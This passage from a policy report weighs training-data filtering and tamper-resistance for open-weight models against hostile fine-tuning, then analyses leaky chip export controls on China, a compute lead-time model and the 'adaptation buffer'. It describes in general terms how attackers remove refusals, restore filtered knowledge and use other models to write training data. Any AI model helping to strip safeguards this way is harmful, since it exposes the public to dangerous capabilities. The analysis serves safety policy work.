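Teaching models falsehoods did not work as a substitute for filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues added invented biology to the training data of filtered models, the models often scored higher on hazardous questions, possibly because even false biology helped them guess the answers.

### Larger models and developers' practice

Evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered individual tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. For the largest, filtering made learning the unwanted subject about 7,000 times less efficient in computing power. The filtered models were ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

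But these models are smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, which have 6.9 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still uses the *Deep Ignorance* models as its example of resistance to fine-tuning. Larger models might also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and so need stricter filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats this as an open question too.

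Several leading developers mention filtering harmful material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that none of the developers had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how well the filtering worked. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards. A month later, OpenAI published one such test, an attack on its own gpt-oss.

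### Tying weights to hardware

Another proposal is to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them, in a protected area that the chip's owner can't read. Someone who copied the file couldn't run or retrain the model without an approved chip. This would suit a company that wants to install a model on a customer's premises without handing over the weights. It fits open release badly, because open weights are meant for anyone to run and change on their own machines. It would also fail if anyone extracted the decrypted weights even once.

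Gomes prefers to put the control in the chips and leave the weights open. The chips would keep verifiable records of training runs and limit large unverified jobs. But removing refusals takes so little computing that a limit low enough to stop it would also block most ordinary fine-tuning. Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack these features, and that verification on this scale raises practical and civil-liberties problems.

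Barnett and colleagues give their lowest readiness grade to both hardware-tied models and models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes. They cite TAR as an example of work toward preventing such fine-tuning.

### The cost of an attack keeps falling

A published model stays the same while the tools for attacking it improve. Gomes cites estimates that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year, which would cut a $100 attack to $34 in three years. That saving hardly matters when the attack is already so cheap. Cheaper training data matters more. If expert-written material is the main obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues believe, an attacker could save a lot of money by having another model find, sort or write it. The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A stronger model could also write better material, unless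 its safeguards prevented this.

An attacker can also switch to a different model. If one developer filters its training data and a competitor later publishes an equally capable model trained without filtering, the attacker can download the competitor's model instead of trying to undo the filtering. The filter therefore delays the attacker only until the first comparable unfiltered release. Better algorithms shorten that delay by making such a model cheaper to train. A more capable model may also need less hostile training to learn a missing subject, or make better use of a document that somebody gives it.

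### Should developers rely on these methods when they release weights?

The best argument for filtering is that a developer already planning to publish its weights can add it using less than 1 per cent of its training compute, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. Honest users are then much less likely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident, and malicious users have to find specialised data. The people who can assemble such data tend to need the model's help least.

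Not every attacker has to do this work. One skilled group could restore the knowledge and upload the altered model for everyone else, as people already do with models stripped of their refusals. Testing can also come too late. Qi and colleagues published their re-evaluation of TAR about four months after the original paper appeared. If a company had released a dangerous model's weights because of the original results, it could not have withdrawn them when it learned of the problem.

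These methods are therefore worth using to make a planned release safer, but they are a poor reason to publish a model that would be too dangerous without them. Filtering could be a stronger reason if the model still lacked the dangerous ability after a serious attack. To show that, independent testers would have to fine-tune the model with good data, give it documents and search tools, and report the worst result instead of the average. They would also have to test the model at full size, which no public study of filtering has yet done for a frontier model.

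## Do controls that leak still buy time?

Known cases give a biased picture of how well a control works, because failures are recorded more often than successes. A smuggler who gets caught appears in an indictment, but there is no record of a buyer who decides the price is too high or a supplier who turns down a suspicious order. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 100 Chinese companies want restricted chips. The control deters 60 from trying to get them, 25 try and give up, and 15 succeed, of which investigators find five. The public then hears about the five companies that got around the control but not the 85 it stopped.

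The smugglers who get caught may not be typical, since the most careful avoid detection. Known smuggling cases are therefore good evidence that a route exists and of how people used it, but not of how often the control fails.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the control. Chatham House treats DeepSeek's success as a sign that controls fail, but a supporter can reply that DeepSeek would have built something better with more chips. Huawei's case is just as ambiguous. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the study of CoCom's record, recalls that commentators called American sanctions on Huawei a "lethal blow" and that the company then recovered, partly by developing its own operating system. The commentators were wrong, but nobody knows how big Huawei would be without the sanctions.

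Whether a control worked also depends on its purpose. CoCom probably helped preserve a Western lead in technology, but for four decades it failed to keep the Soviet Union from being a military equal.

### How AI differs from the older cases

Controls on AI chips have two advantages over controls on most of the older goods. First, the chips come from far fewer suppliers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Soviet buyers of machine tools and foreign buyers of encryption could turn to other suppliers, but a Chinese developer that can't get chips made by TSMC has no comparable second source. Second, the developer needs tens of thousands of chips, while a buyer of machine tools might need only one machine.

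Model weights, answers and research methods are harder to control than most of what CoCom tried to protect, because they are more like encryption software than milling machines.

Fast progress makes stolen goods outdated sooner, but it also makes the rules outdated sooner. It also shortens the time a follower with a given share of the leader's computing power needs to reach the leader's present position.

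Chinese companies also absorb foreign technology well and improve on it, whereas Soviet industry fell behind mainly because it couldn't absorb or spread the technology it obtained. China is also central to the world economy. America's allies in Europe and East Asia have more trade with China to lose than the United States does, and less at stake in the military rivalry. CoCom's members agreed on who the enemy was. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia. It names no target countries and lets each member make its own licensing decisions, so the United States has had to negotiate its chip controls separately with a few countries.

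### A simple model of lead time

Effective compute is the number of operations a developer can perform, adjusted for how efficient its methods are. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *r* each year, and a follower always has a fraction *f* of it. After *t* years, the follower has *f* × *r*<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as the leader has today. It reaches the leader's present level when that product equals 1, which gives:

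delay in years = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*r*)

In an invented example with *r* = 5, a follower with a fifteenth of the leader's compute is ln(15) / ln(5), or about 1.7 years, behind. If smuggling increases the follower's compute by half, to a tenth of the leader's, the delay falls by only about three months, to about 1.4 years.

A leak that multiplies the follower's compute by *k* shortens the delay by ln(*k*) / ln(*r*) years, whatever *f* was before the leak, so each doubling saves the follower the same amount of time.

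The actual value of *r* may be well above 5. McGuire estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If methods also improve threefold a year, *r* is about 13, and every delay is shorter.

| Follower's share of the leader's compute (*f*) | Delay if *r* = 5 | Delay if *r* = 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/15 | 20 months | 13 months |
| 1/10 | 17 months | 11 months |
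| 1/7 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 1/5 | 12 months | 8 months |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its figures imply that China had bought legally or made roughly 1.2 million others, so smuggling increased its supply by about 55 per cent. Under the formula, that increase would save China three months if *r* = 5. The saving would be about one and a half months at the low end of Epoch's estimate and about six months at the high end.

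Renting chips abroad has been at least as useful to Chinese companies as smuggling them. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented chips abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If the United States stopped both completely, China would keep about 55 per cent of its supply and fall a further four and a half months behind if *r* = 5, or three months if *r* = 13.

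A leak into a very small supply can matter much more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's output of computing power in 2028 could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply, it would still reach only about 11 per cent, but that is an elevenfold increase. For a country that depended entirely on Huawei, this increase would shorten the delay by 18 months with *r* = 5. Smuggled memory could therefore do more damage to the controls than smuggled chips of the same value, at least after China comes to rely mostly on its own processors.

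The most important things the model leaves out are open weights and distillation. If the leader publishes the weights of its AI system, a follower can use the system the same day, whatever *f* is. If the follower trains on the system's outputs, it gets some of the benefit of the leader's compute. The model also assumes that *f* is constant and that both sides' methods improve equally fast. It treats each side as a single developer that uses all its compute to get ahead, but companies devote much of theirs to serving customers.

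### How much of the world's computing power does China have?

Estimates of China's share run from 5 to 15 per cent, largely because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | China relative to the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip owners, end of 2025 | Chips that companies own, excluding smuggled and rented ones | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 1/14 |
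| Chip imports, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 1/7 |
| Computing clusters, May 2025 | Performance of clusters in each country | About 75% | 15% | About 1/5 |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also finds that China's share has been falling. The five American companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total.

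ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates that include smuggled chips and rented Western ones. One analyst added up the supply and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI companies need for their work and got 2.8 million. The second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. If there were about 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, as Google's share implies, 2.7 million would be about 14 per cent of the total.

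Export controls account for only part of this gap. American companies also have far more money to spend on chips. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's index, reports 23 times as much private AI investment in the US as in China, though this leaves out the Chinese state's money, so the real difference is smaller. McGuire notes that Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, which gives a rough idea of what China would buy without controls. If China would now have 20 to 25 per cent of the world's AI computing power without controls, instead of 10, the controls have cut its supply by a factor of 2 to 2.5. In the model, that cut causes a delay of five to seven months with *r* = 5, and three to four with *r* = 13.

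This estimate could be badly wrong, because Nvidia's earlier revenue included products other than AI chips and nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have spent in a free market. But it suggests that leaky chip controls have bought months, probably not years.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper of December 2025. Larger companies have since said similar things to investors. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Moonshot depends heavily on chips abroad, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not make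 up for losing them. The same person estimated that Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027, according to the Reuters report carried by The Business Times.

The most quoted evidence is a transcript of a meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with investors in May 2026. The transcript leaked on 23 July. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) takes Liang to be saying that compute is the one thing keeping China's best developers from catching up. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, and that larger competitors needed these more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek still felt short of hardware even though it was getting around the controls.

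But the same transcript also supports a different explanation. In the excerpts published as The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang says the gap is mainly in high-quality labelled data, meaning examples that skilled people have prepared for training. He thinks Chinese companies need time to close this gap, not more money or chips, and expects them to handle the problem fairly well within a year. He also says American developers started earlier and had more money and chips.

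Bloomberg has not verified the transcript. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests at least some of the transcript is genuine. Even genuine statements may be slanted, because a founder who wants investors to pay for more chips has a reason to stress the shortage, and a company that wants Beijing's approval has a reason to sound optimistic about domestic chips. DeepSeek's technical paper is better evidence, because the company published it under its own name for readers who could judge the claim.

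### Why are the models so close?

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The Next Web gives scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 times out of 100. The often-quoted gap of less than 3 per cent means little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any prediction.

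A lag measured in months is easier to interpret. By most estimates, leading Chinese or open-weight models are four to eight months behind, and the Hindustan Times puts the usual gap between Chinese and American developers at around six.

Expressing both gaps in months resolves part of the puzzle. If *r* = 13, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute should be about nine months behind, only a little more than the measured lag. If *r* = 5, it should be about 15 months behind, and the measured lag is less than half of that.

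Distillation and published research probably account for some of what is missing, since they let followers benefit from work they didn't pay for. Efficient methods also help. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model that has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests, largely because its training data was carefully chosen.

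National totals are also a poor guide to what each developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that a large part of the world's AI computing power goes to uses outside the frontier labs, so the leading American developers have less of an advantage than their country does. But Liang thinks China spreads its resources thinly across far too many companies building basic models, whereas the United States has perhaps three.

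A shortage of chips may also limit how many people can use a model more than it limits how good the best model is. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This revenue gap is much closer to the gap in computing power than to the gap in test scores, although lower prices in China explain some of it. A country with excellent models but few chips can still fall behind in using AI.

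Finally, controls take time to affect models because developers kept using chips they had bought before a rule changed. The largest Chinese companies are believed to hold big stockpiles of Nvidia hardware.

These explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If rented chips and distillation have kept Chinese models close, the restrictions of late 2026 should widen the gap. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. That would be three months more than the usual six, about what the model predicts if the United States stops all smuggling and renting. If Chinese models have stayed close mainly because of better methods, the gap should hardly change. The effect of the restrictions won't be immediate, because some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission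 to continue, according to VOA.

### The case against controls and the case for them

Critics of the controls argue that restricting foreign chips helps Chinese chipmakers, as a subsidy would. Zhang Yi, who runs a Chinese technology research firm, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the latest rules could be "an accelerator" for Chinese alternatives. Alibaba expects to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its own subsidiary. Once engineers have rewritten their software for domestic chips, they have less reason to go back to Nvidia, even if the controls end.

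The controls also cost American companies revenue, some of which would have paid for research. They strain alliances as well. American officials have pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies from servicing chipmaking machines in China, which costs those countries business. Chatham House adds that Washington changes its policy so often that allied suppliers can't plan around it.

CoCom's history suggests that these drawbacks grow over time. Its restrictions were supposed to be narrow, but in the 1970s American officials moved from controlling products to controlling the know-how behind them. A 1976 Pentagon report argued that even widespread commercial computers deserved control because they increased Soviet "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives allies more reasons to ignore it. AI controls have also expanded, from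 individual companies to chips and then to rented computing.

Controls can also take useful tools away from defenders, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models did for organisations in allied countries.

Supporters answer that the controls are meant to delay China, so its continued progress does not count against them. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint" on China's AI progress. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. On this view, a control still works if it lets through several hundred thousand chips but keeps out several million.

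Supporters also think critics exaggerate how much controls push China to replace American chips with its own. Huawei already can't fill its orders, and the Institute for Progress argues that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. After the United States approved sales of the H200, for example, China in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. McGuire suspected that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was a negotiating tactic, but either way, permission to buy American chips did not stop Beijing from promoting its own. The main obstacle to replacing American chips is still supply. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable.

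Much of this disagreement is about timing. The delay comes first, while most of the drawbacks come later, when Chinese chips improve and allies lose patience. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive should be willing to accept those drawbacks. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the rivalry as long and just beginning, which makes a temporary lead worth less. It also notes that the Soviet Union trailed the United States in technology from the 1970s and was still dangerous, so even a lasting lead may not bring much security.

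### What researchers have measured

Economists have better data on the cost to American exporters than on the delay to Chinese developers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls with other suppliers, before and after the restrictions.

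The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced this business with new partners in the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers' shares did worse than expected, which reduced their market value by about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

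This is good evidence that controls have real costs and affect more trade than they formally cover. It is weak evidence about AI chips, because Nvidia has had more demand for them elsewhere than it could easily meet, so a lost Chinese sale may have cost it less. It also doesn't show whether the barred companies fell behind.

A similar study of Chinese AI developers would be difficult because the October 2022 rule applied to all of them at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The rule on rented computing would be easier to study. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which combine Nvidia and domestic chips. Researchers could compare how much each group's releases slow down in 2027. But the comparison would cover only a handful of companies, and safeguards against distillation will affect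 both groups at the same time.

### What to do with the delay

Delaying a dangerous capability doesn't make anyone safer if everyone is just as unprepared when it arrives. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made this argument in an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability at the frontier and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". Because the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, she thinks trying to stop the spread permanently would require ever more intrusive controls and fail anyway. She argues that governments should instead expect the capability to spread and use the buffer to prepare.

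Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe such preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Measures can help avoid harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. With AI-assisted hacking, for example, police can deter attackers, companies can fix vulnerable software, and hospitals can restore their systems from backups. These measures don't require knowing who has the model, so they work equally well against smugglers, thieves and people who download open weights.

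One objection is that the buffer may last only months. The measured lags are four to eight months, and the chip controls may account for about half of that. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a lasting lead.

Whether a few months are enough depends on the task. A software company can fix a serious flaw in days or weeks, but attackers can exploit the flaw until the fix reaches users, as the October 2026 experiment with Firefox showed. Replacing a hospital's old computers takes years, and so can passing a law that requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A six-month buffer helps with these only if the work started long before.

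New capabilities also keep arriving. If a dangerous one appears every three months and each has a six-month buffer, defenders will always be preparing for two at once.

Governments can also lengthen the buffer by finding out about dangerous capabilities sooner. One way is for government agencies to test models before release, which Anthropic has already promised to allow. Three months of extra warning help someone who has to fix vulnerable software as much as three months of extra delay, and the extra warning doesn't require an ally to give up any sales.
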